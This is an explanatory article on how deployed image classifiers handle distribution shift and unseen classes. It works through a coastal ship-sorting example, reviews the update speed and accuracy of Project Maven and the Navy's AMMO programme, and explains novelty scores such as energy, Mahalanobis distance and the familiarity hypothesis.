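# Adapting Deployed Classifiers to New Classes and Changed Missions

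## What a deployed classifier is and what can change around it

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one name from a fixed list. Engineers train it by running many pictures that people have already labeled with those names through a neural network and adjusting the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its answers mostly agree with the labels. A classifier is deployed once somebody relies on its answers in daily work, such as counting ships in a strait or sorting X-rays in a clinic. The engineers settle the list of names before training starts, and the training pictures come from particular places and seasons. Later, objects turn up that aren't on the list, a new camera makes familiar objects look different, and the people who use the answers come to want different ones. Several branches of machine learning, including continual learning, domain adaptation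 and open-world recognition, study how to adapt a classifier to such changes quickly and without damaging what it already does well.

Suppose a coastal authority uses a classifier to sort ships in overhead images of a shipping lane into five classes: cargo ship, tanker, fishing boat, ferry and tug. About 1,000 ships pass each day. Then an offshore wind farm opens and brings a sixth type, the service vessel that carries technicians to the turbines. Service vessels make up 1% of the traffic, or about ten ships a day. Real systems work on a far larger scale. *Satellite Imagery and AI* (2023) reports that the maritime platform Skylight ran four vessel-detection models on more than 1.9 terabytes of satellite imagery a day, for 308 organisations in over 60 countries.

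### One image through the network

The network receives a picture of a ship as a grid of brightness values. The encoder, which comes first and makes up most of the network, turns this grid into a list of numbers called the embedding. Similar inputs should get similar embeddings, so those of two ferries on different days should be close together, and a tanker's should be further away. In *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026) compared six encoders on radar images of ships, with embeddings of between 384 and 2,048 numbers. The last layer, the head, turns the embedding into one score for each known class. In the simplest case, each score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding.

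The encoder and the head can come from different developers. Awais and colleagues kept all six encoders frozen, leaving their weights unchanged, and trained only a small head for the ships. *DINOv3* (2025) describes two encoders, one for web images and one for satellite images. Also kept frozen, they set new best results between them on 12 of 15 tasks with overhead imagery. An operator who can leave the encoder unchanged has far fewer weights to adjust when something changes.

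The scores can be any numbers, positive or negative. A formula called softmax turns them into probabilities. With five scores s₁ to s₅, the probability of class k is

pₖ = exp(sₖ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + exp(s₃) + exp(s₄) + exp(s₅)).

Suppose a service vessel passes and the classifier scores its image 1.0 for cargo ship, 0.5 for tanker, 2.0 for fishing boat, 3.0 for ferry and 2.5 for tug. Softmax converts these scores to 6%, 4%, 17%, 46% and 28% (rounded), and the ship is recorded as a ferry. Because softmax divides by the total over the five listed classes, their probabilities always add up to one, leaving nothing for "none of these". *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) describes a network that labelled a picture of rocks "baseball", because some listed class always has the highest score. The highest probability can also be large for an object outside the listed classes,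 so checking for low values does not reliably detect such objects.

The classifier therefore gives each of the day's ten service vessels one of five wrong names. This lowers its overall accuracy by at most one percentage point, a drop that is easy to overlook.

A classifier of this sort needs an image of a single ship. A detector takes a whole scene, draws a box around each object it finds and names the object. Its training data must therefore include locations as well as class names. *FGSD* (2020), a collection of satellite images from large ports, gives each ship a fine-grained class, an upright box and a rotated box. Locating objects is itself hard because they can fill very little of the scene. In the radar images of *xView3-SAR* (2022), the boxes cover only 0.005% of the pixels. Besides misnaming an unlisted type of ship, a detector may treat it as background and draw no box, which leaves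 no wrong name for anyone to correct. In the coastal example, a detector cuts out the ships and the classifier names them.

### Four kinds of change

Distribution shift is any difference between a model's training data and the data it now receives. Let x be an image and y the class of the ship in it. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, sorts shifts into covariate, label and concept shift. For an operator, it makes sense to count ship classes missing from the model's list as a fourth group.

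In covariate shift, the images look different, but the correct class for any given image stays the same. In symbols, p(x) changes while p(y|x), the probability of each class given the image, does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Winter may cause covariate shift for the ship classifier if all its training images were taken in summer, because the lower sun casts longer shadows across the decks. A ferry should still be classified as a ferry, but its embedding may fall in a region where the training data had few ferries or none.

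In label shift, the class frequencies p(y) change but the appearance of each class, p(x|y), does not. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia predictor trained on data in which 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January, the model predicts pneumonia for 5% of patients. An outbreak doesn't change how pneumonia looks on an X-ray, but it makes an ambiguous X-ray more likely to show pneumonia. The opening of the fishing season can cause the same kind of shift for a ship classifier. Suppose a blurred image is twice as likely given a tug as given a fishing boat. If the two are equally common, the odds are two to one that the image shows a tug. Once fishing boats outnumber tugs four to one, the odds are two to one that the same image shows a fishing boat.

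In real data, the two changes usually occur together. Awais and colleagues used two collections of radar images with the same three ship classes, one with a resolution of about 1.5 metres and the other about 20. Their best model, trained on the sharper images, had a balanced accuracy of 73.4% on that collection and 36.8% on the coarser one. (Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one; guessing gives 33.3%.) Part of the drop comes from the coarser images being harder to classify, since even a head trained on them reached only 53.2%. But the class proportions also differ, with tankers making up 30% of the sharp collection and 2% of the coarse one. The comparison doesn't show how much of the drop is due to the images and how much to the class proportions.

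A novel class is a kind of object not on the list at training time, like the service vessel. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (2025) defines it as a class that occurs in the new data but never in the training data, while the known classes look the same but may occur at different rates. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance* puts the arrival of a new class under label shift, whereas *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls it semantic shift. One reason to distinguish a novel class from a change in rates is that the correction Lipton and colleagues propose for changed rates does not work for a novel class. It weights each class by its new rate divided by its old one, so they have to assume that every class in the new data also occurred in the old. The service vessel's old rate is zero, which makes the ratio undefined.

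The fourth kind of change starts with the users. The authority can decide to record car ferries separately from passenger ferries even if the light, ships and traffic stay the same. The same image then needs a different label, which is concept shift, a change in p(y|x). Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Learning with Evolving Class Ontologies*, show how common this is in datasets for self-driving cars. The second version of Mapillary, a collection of street scenes, went from 66 classes to 116. It split "sidewalk" into sidewalk and driveway, and merged some other classes. *CLEO* (2024) adds that the classes created by a split may not cover all of the old class.

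Users can also change how serious they consider each kind of error. After an oil spill, the authority may worry more about tankers. The classifier's probabilities are no worse than before, but people should use them differently. The ship in the worked example was recorded as a ferry despite a 4% chance of being a tanker, and that chance may now be worth a second look. The mission context consists of the class definitions, the seriousness of each kind of error, the place of use, and the rate of each class there.

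### The update cycle

The response to any of these changes has five steps: someone notices the problem, people label examples, and engineers change the model, test it, and release it. *Towards Open World Recognition* (Bendale and Boult, 2014) formalizes the first three steps for new classes. Its system has a recognition function with a novelty detector, which provisionally labels doubtful inputs zero, for "unknown"; a labelling process, which is left to people; and a learning function, which adds the newly named classes to the existing set. *Towards Open World Object Detection* (2021) applies this scheme to object detectors and repeats it for as long as the detector is in service. There, people also choose which unknown objects to label, since only some of the many are worth adding as classes.

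The 2014 definition ends once the model has learned. An operator has more to do, because the new model replaces one that people already depend on and may be worse than the old one in unintended ways.

Fast updates were a goal from the start. Bendale and Boult asked for minimal downtime, even for learning, at a time when training a network on 1,000 classes took five or six days. Update time runs from the first sighting of a problem to a corrected model in use, so training is only part of it. In the coastal example, an analyst who checks 50 ships a day at random will find a service vessel about once every two days. Collecting 20 takes about 40 days, and in that time the classifier will mislabel 400 of them. In this case, a better way to find service vessels could save more time than faster training.

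The analyst corrects the classifier by marking an output as wrong and giving the right label. The analyst can do this only if they can tell what the right label is. *xView3-SAR* warns that it is difficult, "if not impossible", to label by hand whether a vessel in a radar image is a fishing vessel. In such cases the right label has to come from a source other than the image.

### Novel-class accuracy and retained accuracy

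To judge an update takes two measurements. Novel-class accuracy is accuracy on fresh examples of the added classes, meaning examples that played no part in the training. Retained accuracy is accuracy, after the update, on the classes and conditions the model handled before. (If the update answers a change of season or sensor, accuracy under the new conditions takes the place of novel-class accuracy.)

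A single average accuracy is not enough to judge a classifier after classes are added, because it can hide complete failure on the new ones. *Latest Advancements Towards Catastrophic Forgetting under Data Scarcity* (Ma'sum, Pratama and Skrjanc, 2025) surveys methods for adding classes in several rounds from a handful of examples each. One of them, L2P, keeps a large encoder frozen and trains a few small additions to it. On CIFAR-100, a standard test with 100 classes of small photographs, L2P finished with 92.07% accuracy on the original classes and 0.00% on the added ones, yet its average accuracy over all rounds was 70.74%.

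Improving one of the two measures tends to worsen the other. *FIRE* (2026) describes this, in the customary terms, as a tradeoff between stability, a model's ability to preserve what it has learned, and plasticity, its ability to adapt to new tasks. One cause is that old and new classes share weights, so training on new examples can overwrite what the old classes need. A sharp loss of this kind is called catastrophic forgetting. Another cause would remain even if no old weight changed. Where two types look alike, the classifier can assign images to the new class only by taking them from an old one. Suppose the ship classifier gets a sixth score, for "service vessel", and the image in the worked example gets 3.2 for it. That beats the 3.0 for "ferry", so the service vessel is now labelled correctly. But a real ferry whose image yields the same six scores, and which used to be labelled correctly,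 is now labelled a service vessel.

Experiments show a trade-off between learning new classes and retaining old ones. *CL3DOD* (2026) tested ways of adding classes to a detector for outdoor scenes. Simply training it further on the new classes produced an average-forgetting score of 38.10. Freezing the old network and adding to it largely preserved the old classes, but detection quality on the new ones reached only 22.01 out of 100. The method *CL3DOD* proposes reached 68.79 on the new classes and kept 99.1% of its original performance on the old ones, so the size of the trade-off depends heavily on the method. The survey by Ma'sum and colleagues shows a similar pattern. Replacing L2P's head with one that compares an embedding with each class's average embedding, or prototype, lowers accuracy on the original classes by 10 points and raises accuracy on the added ones from zero to 57.93%. Another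 method in the survey, ASP, reached 91.03% on the original classes and 80.34% on the added ones.

Even a small loss of accuracy on the old types can outweigh the coastal authority's gain from an update, because the new class is so rare. Naming every service vessel correctly gains ten ships a day, but each percentage point of accuracy lost on the old types misnames 9.9, since they make up 990 of the 1,000 daily ships. An update that recognises the new type perfectly but loses slightly more than one point on the old ones therefore increases the total number of errors. The authority might still want it if missing a service vessel matters more than recording a tug as a ferry.

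## How fielded classifiers have fared in new places, and how fast they were updated

Two US military programmes give some idea of how classifiers perform in new places and how quickly their operators can respond. Project Maven, which the Defense Department started in April 2017, finds objects in drone video. Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations), which began in 2022, updates the models that underwater drones use to find mines. The figures come from programme officials, their contractors, and journalists who interviewed both. These sources don't provide the test images, so outsiders can't repeat the measurements.

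### Project Maven's first deployment

Maven's developers began with 38 classes of objects, according to the Defense Department's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*. According to Allen (2017), people labelled more than 150,000 images by hand for the first training sets, and the first algorithms reached intelligence analysts in early December 2017.

Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* gives the best-known accuracy figures from the trial, in which analysts watched video from a ScanEagle, a small drone. A few days in, the computer correctly identified objects such as people, cars and types of building about 60% of the time. Just over a week in, the figure was around 80%. The team had refined the algorithm six times in about eight days.

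Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw the project, attributed the early errors to the location. The team had trained the algorithm on thousands of hours of archived drone video from the Middle East. He explained that a new site might have more scrub, fewer buildings, or animals that some of the training videos never showed. His examples cover several kinds of shift. Scrub changes the background behind familiar objects, fewer buildings change the class frequencies, and the animals may not be on the list of classes.

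Officials disagree about where Maven's algorithm was first deployed and how fast staff updated it. Government Executive places the trial at an undisclosed location in the Middle East. In May 2018 Lieutenant Colonel Garry Floyd, Maven's deputy chief, said that the first deployment was in Africa Command, the US headquarters for operations in Africa, and that staff retrained the algorithm six times in five days. The trade outlets C4ISRNET and Defense Daily both reported this from the same conference, so they count as one account. In Defense Daily's version, Floyd prefaced the number with "I think". *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's book on Maven, names Somalia as the place of the first deployment. Government Executive also reports that the Middle Eastern training video did not match the region where the team deployed,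 which fits Africa better. The disagreement over pace matters less, because an average of either 20 or 32 hours per update is fast for a neural network in a war zone.

The rise from 60% to 80% is harder to interpret. If both numbers are right, the error rate fell by half in about a week. But the article doesn't say who measured them, or on which video. If the team tested the later versions on scenes that analysts had just corrected, some of the gain would come from testing the algorithm on its training data. Even a fair test at the new site wouldn't measure how well the retrained algorithm did on the old Middle Eastern video, and nobody reports that.

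Accounts of the users' reactions also conflict. That December, Allen reported strong praise from military intelligence users but gave no test figures. According to Kraus, the special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found it useful at times, with a contractor's help, and during one live raid an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had missed. Even then, more than half of its detections were wrong.

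That last figure may not contradict the officials' 80%, because the two may measure different things. Suppose a drone films 100 vehicles and the detector draws 200 boxes. If 80 of those boxes each correctly identify a different vehicle, the detector has found 80% of the vehicles, but 60% of its boxes are wrong. It's unclear from the published figures which share the officials meant, and the two figures may also come from different weeks.

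The balance between the two shares also depends on the confidence limit the operator sets. Floyd described a sliding control with which some operators might show only detections rated at 80% or higher, while others might lower the limit to 20% to catch things they would otherwise miss. Lowering the limit adds both correct and incorrect boxes. Two analysts using the same model on the same video can therefore see quite different error rates, so an accuracy figure means little without the limit used.

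### What the "Train AI" button did

Maven's developers built a "train AI" button into the analysts' screens. C4ISRNET reports an example from Floyd in which an algorithm mistook a palm tree for a person. An analyst who saw the mistake pressed the button, and the software captured video frames from before and after that moment. The team moved the frames out of the theatre of operations and into its labelling system, where people relabelled them. The company that had developed the algorithm retrained and optimised it, and the team sent the new version back to the field. Floyd said they had expected this to take a long time but managed it in "a day or so or even less".

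The button's name is a little misleading, because pressing it started a series of tasks for labellers and engineers rather than training the model immediately. The speed of an update depended largely on how quickly those people could respond. The button also collected neighbouring video frames, which show the same palm tree from almost the same angle, so a model learns less about palm trees from a hundred of them than from single pictures of a hundred trees.

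The labellers were a weak point. Manson told The Wire China that volunteers from the military services weren't good or consistent enough, and that some got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the imagery. Floyd, however, praised airmen who labelled images while they waited for orders or security clearances. After the volunteers, the team tried a series of companies, with varying success. Labelling remains expensive. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which oversees part of Maven, has a $700 million contract out for that work alone.

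Floyd expected Maven to end up with separate algorithms for separate regions, and operators to choose among them. This avoids one form of forgetting, because retraining a copy of the model for Africa doesn't reduce accuracy in the Middle East if the old model stays in service there. But someone has to maintain several models and pick the right one, and a region that nobody planned for would start without a model.

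### The Philippines, Ukraine and the Pacific

Manson told The Wire China that Maven's algorithms eventually became good enough in desert conditions, but that their accuracy fell to 30% or lower in the Philippines, where the background was largely green and the objects were different.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the algorithms couldn't recognise objects in snow, a case of covariate shift, and they couldn't recognise tanks. They also couldn't tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, so they were no use for judging whether a strike had succeeded. This last failure has as much to do with a change in what users needed as with the images. A classifier with a single class for tanks can label a wreck correctly without telling users that the tank has been destroyed.

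Detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. In response, the Americans collected more satellite imagery, including pictures of the long line of Russian tanks on the way to Kyiv, and asked the companies that supplied the algorithms to retrain them. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes retraining overnight, with calls to Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business for a better algorithm. In The Wire China, she says that scores started to come back up, "but that took time". Both accounts can be true, since a single round of training may fit into a night, while collecting suitable images and repeating the round takes much longer. Kraus writes that by May 2022, about three months after the invasion, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps had overcome some early technical difficulties and was frequently passing likely targets to the Ukrainians with Maven's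 help.

It would be useful to know how the retrained algorithms did on tanks elsewhere in Ukraine. A column on one road provides many overhead pictures of similar vehicles in similar weather. A model could improve a lot on such pictures without getting much better at finding a single tank under trees.

More data doesn't always make a classifier accurate enough. In 2023 the Pentagon began a large effort to collect imagery of Chinese vessels and train algorithms to detect boats. Officials have since shown the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that can recognise a Chinese destroyer. Yet Manson reports that accuracy is still "not where anyone would want it to be", despite an enormous amount of data. One reason is that some of the boats that carry the algorithms have only one camera, and a drop of spray on the lens can interrupt the tracking.

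Some of these failures were a foreseeable result of how Maven worked. *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an excerpt from Manson's book, describes how Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran the project, pushed the military to use minimally tested systems in live wars. He argued that the only way to improve AI was to put it on the battlefield before it was ready. His team also had no figures for how accurately human analysts did the same work, so it couldn't easily tell whether an algorithm was better or worse than a person.

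Manson's reporting is more critical than the officials' statements, and she had access to many people inside the project. But her interviews and Kraus's review all draw on the same book, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

### Confident errors, and a case with published measurements

An analyst can cope with a model that performs badly in a new place if the model's confidence also drops. In 2021, an Air Force general described a target-recognition test in which confidence stayed high. The developers had trained the system on one missile seen at a slant, and the test used several missiles seen from almost directly overhead. The system was right about 25% of the time, but its confidence was 90%. Maven's sliding control would offer little protection against such errors, because a threshold of 80% would let them through. Here too, the public has an official's summary but no data.

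Ecologists have published their measurements. They use camera traps, which photograph passing animals automatically, and want classifiers that work at cameras set up after training. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) included iWildCam, a set of these pictures with 182 classes, in *WILDS*, a collection of tests for distribution shift. They trained a network on images from 243 cameras, then tested it on new images from the same cameras and on images from 48 others.

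The network classified 75.7% of the images correctly at the familiar cameras and 71.6% at the new ones. Macro F1, a score that gives every species equal weight, fell much further, from 47.0 to 31.0. For each species, it combines the share of that species' pictures that the network finds with the share of pictures given that species' name that really show it, then averages the results over all species. Most of the damage from the move was to species with few pictures, which had little effect on overall accuracy because a few common classes make up most of the images.

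Later networks do better in both settings. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Goyal, Kumar and colleagues (2023) started from a much larger encoder already trained on captioned images. Their model reached a macro F1 of 59.9 at familiar cameras and 46.0 at new ones, so it does about as well at new cameras as the 2021 network did at familiar ones. The gap between the two settings shrank only slightly, from 16 points in 2021 to about 14 in 2023. A better encoder improves performance in a new place, but a model trained on images from that place still has an advantage, which is what updating is meant to provide.

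### Project AMMO and the six-month update

The Navy had a similar problem with its mine-hunting drones, which use sonar and cameras. When the drones moved from one locale to another, their vision system began to produce false alarms. Beck and Plumb (2025), who at the time led the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, and the Pentagon's office for data and AI, describe the case in *DIU and CDAO*. DIU officials told Bloomberg in 2024 that the

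false alarms occurred because objects look different on sand than on rock or among debris, and the bottom of the Red Sea looks different from the bottom off Hawaii. Sailors who check the images have to tell explosives from fish traps.

Updating the model took six months. Beck and Plumb blame the Pentagon's separate secure networks, which meant staff had to fly hard drives from place to place. Domino Data Lab, one of the companies in the project, gives another cause in *Mean time to effect* (2026): new recognition software had to wait for the drones' maintenance schedule. A delay this long can defeat the purpose of an update, since a model corrected for winter conditions, for example, would arrive in summer.

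DIU hired five companies in 2022 to supply tools for monitoring, retraining and redeploying the models. Developers such as Northrop Grumman and SeeByte built the mine detectors themselves. The tools were tested in a naval exercise in the fall of 2023. Edwards, in *DIU, Navy Issue Success Memos to 5 Machine Learning Operations Toolset Providers*, quotes a Navy programme manager as saying that participants collected sensor data, trained new models to handle a wider range of threats, and sent the updated models back to the operators. The time needed for updates fell by 97%. Three per cent of six months is about five and a half days, which agrees with the "few days" in Beck and Plumb and the "less than one week" that Major Nick Ksiazek of DIU gave Bloomberg.

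So the buyers' figures are consistent with one another, as one would expect if they all describe the same exercise. The sellers' figures vary more:

| Who made the claim | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Beck and Plumb, for the Pentagon | six months to update | a few days |
| Ksiazek of DIU, in Bloomberg | six months to deploy | less than one week |
| Domino | 12 months to retrain, six months to deploy | six days for each |
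| A case study of Domino's work | 12 months to retrain, six months to deploy | two weeks for each |

The case study of Domino Data Lab's work for the Navy implies that deployment became about 13 times faster. Domino's own figure of six days would make it about 30 times faster. It is also unclear whether the old 12 months for retraining included the six months for deployment. If it didn't, a full update took a year and a half. Thomas Robinson, Domino's chief operating officer, told CBN News that the old process needed almost a year to retrain and redeploy a model, which suggests that it did. Similarly, the six days may cover the whole cycle today. If they don't, an update takes 12 days.

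Some reports claim more than the exercise showed. In April 2026 the Navy awarded Domino a follow-on contract worth up to $99.7 million. *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options* (Stone, 2026), a Reuters report published during the effort to clear Iranian mines from the Strait of Hormuz, attributes the cut from six months to days to the company. A Navy spokesman was not immediately able to comment. Robinson told Reuters that drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian mines "in a week rather than a year", but he was illustrating what the software might do and did not claim that the Navy had done it. The contract shows that the Navy values the tools, as does an earlier award, reported in Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025), under which the work was to expand beyond mines. Neither award shows how well an updated model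 finds a new type of mine.

Updating classifiers within hours is still an ambition. Robinson told CBN News that Domino's target is one day. Floyd came closest to claiming updates within hours, saying "or even less" about Maven at a conference, but no record of a particular update supports the remark.

The larger gap in AMMO's public record is accuracy. None of these accounts gives the number of false alarms the drones raised before and after an update, or the number of mines they missed. Bloomberg reports that combing the sea floor takes half as long, and that missions need ten fewer sailors and are two days shorter. But those gains come mainly from having a model sort the images instead of a sailor, and they don't show that a model updated in six days is as good as one updated in six months.

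### Where the time goes

DIU's *Latent AI*, a catalogue entry for one of AMMO's suppliers, lists the steps of an update as monitoring, moving data off the device, retraining, converting the model for particular hardware, validation and redeployment. Maven's process adds labelling, and a military operator also needs permission to use the updated model. Once someone has noticed a problem, the time needed for an update divides roughly as follows.

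| Stage | What happens | What the accounts report |
|---|---|---|
| Data transfer | Images from the field reach the developers | AMMO: staff once flew hard drives around, a main cause of the six months |
| Labelling | People name the objects in the new images | Maven: part of the "day or so"; AMMO: no separate figure |
| Training | Developers adjust the model and fit it to the device | AMMO: 12 months to six days by Domino's count, which may include other stages |
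| Testing | Developers check the new model | No separate figure for either programme |
| Approval | Someone with authority permits its use | AMMO: Domino mentions accreditation requirements but no duration |
| Delivery | The new model reaches the device | AMMO: once waited for maintenance; now goes out remotely when a drone surfaces |

The accounts explain only the time saved at the two ends of the process, in data transfer and delivery, where AMMO's engineers replaced flights and maintenance visits with network connections. Moving a file faster does no harm to the model inside it, but an operator can also save time by doing less testing and approval, and the total update time would look just as good. Beck and Plumb say they expect suppliers to deliver data for regression tests, which check whether a new version has lost something the old one could do, but they don't say how long those tests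 took in the exercise.

The reports also don't specify when they started timing the updates. In an exercise, the organisers know that new threats are coming and can have people ready to collect data. A real operator has to notice the problem first and then find enough examples of it, and none of the AMMO figures include that time.

The coastal authority's random checks take about 40 days to find 20 service vessels, and this search would soon become the largest part of the delay as the later stages were shortened. If those stages took 180 days, the corrected model would be ready after 220 days, by which time 2,200 service vessels would have been mislabelled. Cutting the later stages to six days, as in AMMO, would reduce the total to 46 days and 460 errors. Cutting them to one day, Robinson's target, would prevent only 50 more errors. If the authority kept the six-day process but found its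 20 examples in ten days, it would have a new model after 16 days and 160 errors.

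## Recognising that an object belongs to no known class

The coastal authority would find its 20 service vessels much sooner if software could pick out ships that don't seem to fit any of the five classes. Researchers call this task open-set recognition. The system has to name objects from the known classes and set aside all others. It can't learn what the others look like, because the training images don't include them.

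The software usually computes a novelty score for each image, a number that should be higher for unfamiliar objects. It then compares the score with a threshold set by the operator. If the score is below the threshold, the software keeps the classifier's answer; otherwise, it sends the image to an analyst, who decides what it shows.

The analyst is necessary because a high score can have more than one cause. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning* (2025), samples above the threshold may come from new classes or from known classes whose appearance has drifted. A service vessel and a ferry with long winter shadows could get the same score, though only the service vessel calls for a new class.

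### Computing a novelty score

The simplest score uses the softmax probabilities. It takes the highest of the five and treats a low value as a sign of novelty:

novelty = 1 − max(p₁, ..., p₅).

The service vessel in the worked example had a top probability of 0.46, for ferry, so its novelty score is 0.54. A clear picture of a cargo ship with class scores of 4, 1, 0, 0 and 0 would have a top probability of about 0.905, so its novelty score would be only about 0.095.

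However, softmax depends only on the differences between the class scores. Suppose another image gets −6, −9, −10, −10 and −10. Each score is ten lower than the corresponding score for the cargo ship, so every exponential shrinks by the same factor, which cancels when softmax divides by the total. The top probability is again 0.905, even though the evidence for every class is far weaker.

The energy score uses the total itself:

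E = −log(exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + exp(s₃) + exp(s₄) + exp(s₅)).

Higher energy suggests novelty. The cargo ship has an energy of −4.10 and the other image 5.90, so this score reflects the full difference of ten. But the top probability is a clearer sign of novelty for the service vessel, whose energy of −3.78 is close to the cargo ship's because several moderate class scores add up to nearly as much as one high one. The maximum logit, a still simpler score, is the highest raw class score, and low values suggest novelty.

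How often class scores all fall together depends on the network. In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) trained a network in which the head's weights for each number in the embedding added up to almost zero across the classes. If the head adds no constants to the scores, an image's class scores must also add up to about zero, so they can't all drop by a large amount. Weaker evidence would instead bring the scores closer together, which also lowers the top probability. This may be why the maximum logit did only slightly better than the top probability in their tests.

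Other methods measure distance between embeddings. Let z be the embedding of the new image and μₖ the prototype of class k, its average embedding. The Mahalanobis score is the squared distance to the nearest prototype:

d = minₖ (z − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μₖ).

The matrix Σ describes how embeddings vary within a class. Including its inverse makes a deviation count for less in directions where ships of the same class already differ a lot. A nearest-neighbour score does without prototypes and takes the distance to the closest training embedding zᵢ:

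d = minᵢ ‖z − zᵢ‖.

Comparing an object with individual training embeddings, rather than with the class average, suits a class with distinct subtypes. If harbour tugs and ocean tugs form two separate clusters, their average may lie in an empty region between them, and an unfamiliar ship could fall close to it. However, the operator has to store and search many training embeddings.

### False alarms when new objects are rare

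Suppose a detector flags 80% of ships from new classes and 5% of ships from known ones. It flags eight of the day's ten service vessels and about 50 of the 990 known ships. The analyst gets about 58 alarms a day, and only 14% of them are for ships from a new class.

By checking the alarms, the analyst would still collect 20 examples in two and a half days, compared with 40 days for random checks, while doing only slightly more checking each day. But the authority shouldn't let software act on the alarms without an analyst, since about six in seven are wrong.

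The same detector would look much better in a typical research test. *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023) notes that such tests usually contain equal numbers of familiar and novel samples. With 500 of each, the detector would raise 400 correct alarms and 25 false ones, so 94% of its alarms would be right.

Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUROC, the area under a curve that compares correct and false alarms at every threshold. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen new object gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen known one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on how common new objects are, so an operator can't use it to predict how many false alarms there will be.

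The eight service vessels found each day are also a biased sample, because the two that the detector misses are probably the ones that look most like known ships. If the authority collects all its examples this way, it will train and test the updated classifier on the easier cases, and the measured accuracy on the new class will be too high. Some random checks are therefore worth keeping.

### The familiarity hypothesis

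Dietterich and Guyer propose that detectors based on class scores work mainly by detecting the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. An encoder learns to detect visual features that help distinguish the training classes, and the head adds up the evidence from them for each class. An unfamiliar object activates fewer of these features, so even its highest class score tends to be low.

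To test this, Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. At one activation level, images from the six known classes triggered about ten features on average, while images from the other four classes triggered six features.

In another experiment, they blurred the main object in each picture and left the background sharp, which showed which features depended on the object. Among the pictures of unknown objects, they then took the one whose highest class score was lowest and compared it with the average for its assigned class. Missing features that normally count towards the class had lowered the score by 6.2, and all other kinds of feature together had lowered it by another 1.3. Across 857 pictures of unknown objects, the missing features explained nearly all the variation in the novelty score.

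If the hypothesis is right, obscuring a known object should make it look new. When Dietterich and Guyer replaced clear pictures of known objects with blurred ones, AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.54, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. A ferry partly covered by cloud could be mistaken for a new object in the same way.

The hypothesis also predicts that a network that has learned more features will detect unknown classes better. In a test with ten known and ten unknown classes, training on 80 additional classes raised AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886. This result is less conclusive than the blurring experiment, because extra training data could improve an encoder for other reasons. It still suggests that the coastal authority could train its encoder on many types of ship, even if it only wants five names in its reports.

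Because this mechanism relies on missing features, its main weakness is new classes that resemble known ones. A service vessel with a hull and deck like a tug's triggers most of the tug features, so it is hard to recognise as new. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap", in which classifiers tend to confuse new categories with similar known ones, and to do so with high confidence. Dietterich and Guyer tested a network trained to recognise 1,000 classes from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, on two other sets of 1,000 classes. The maximum logit reached an AUROC of 0.82 on the easier set and 0.73 on the harder one, while the Mahalanobis score reached 0.63 and 0.52.

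An unknown object is also hard to recognise when a known object appears in the same picture, since the known object supplies all the familiar features. Dietterich and Guyer recommend locating the objects first and scoring each one separately. The coastal system already does this when its detector cuts out individual ships.

### Whether these scores measure novelty at all

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make a more general criticism of out-of-distribution detection, the broader task of finding any input that differs in kind from the training data. This task uses the same scores. Li and colleagues argue that class scores measure uncertainty about which known label to choose, while distances show whether an embedding is unusual. Neither is the probability that an object comes from outside the known classes.

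A classifier's confidence does not reliably show whether an object belongs to a known class. A blurred picture of a small ship may leave the classifier unsure whether it shows a tug or a fishing boat, even though both are known classes. A model trained only to separate cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane a dog if it happens to have the features the model uses to tell them apart.

Embeddings don't solve the problem if the encoder never learned the relevant difference. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy. When they showed it dogs, the embeddings overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats, because training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs. The Mahalanobis score separated the dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 0.537.

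Their larger tests suggest that the false-alarm example assumed too accurate a detector. For 14 models trained to recognise the ImageNet classes, they set thresholds that accepted 95% of images from those classes as known. At those thresholds, methods based on class scores also accepted, on average, more than 60% of images from outside the classes. With those rates, the coastal authority would get about 50 false alarms a day and fewer than four correct ones.

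Results are worst where new classes resemble known ones. *BootOOD* (2025) reports that methods which score a finished classifier's outputs often stop improving in such cases. Li and colleagues tried to measure how much of this is due to the embeddings. They trained a simple classifier on embeddings of known and unknown objects, although a real detector would have no examples of the unknown ones in advance. Even with the largest encoder they tried, a version of DINOv2 (the predecessor of DINOv3), the classifier's AUROC was more than five percentage points below perfect on a hard set of new classes. They call this error irreducible, which may be slightly too strong because their classifier could only draw straight boundaries, but real detectors did considerably worse.

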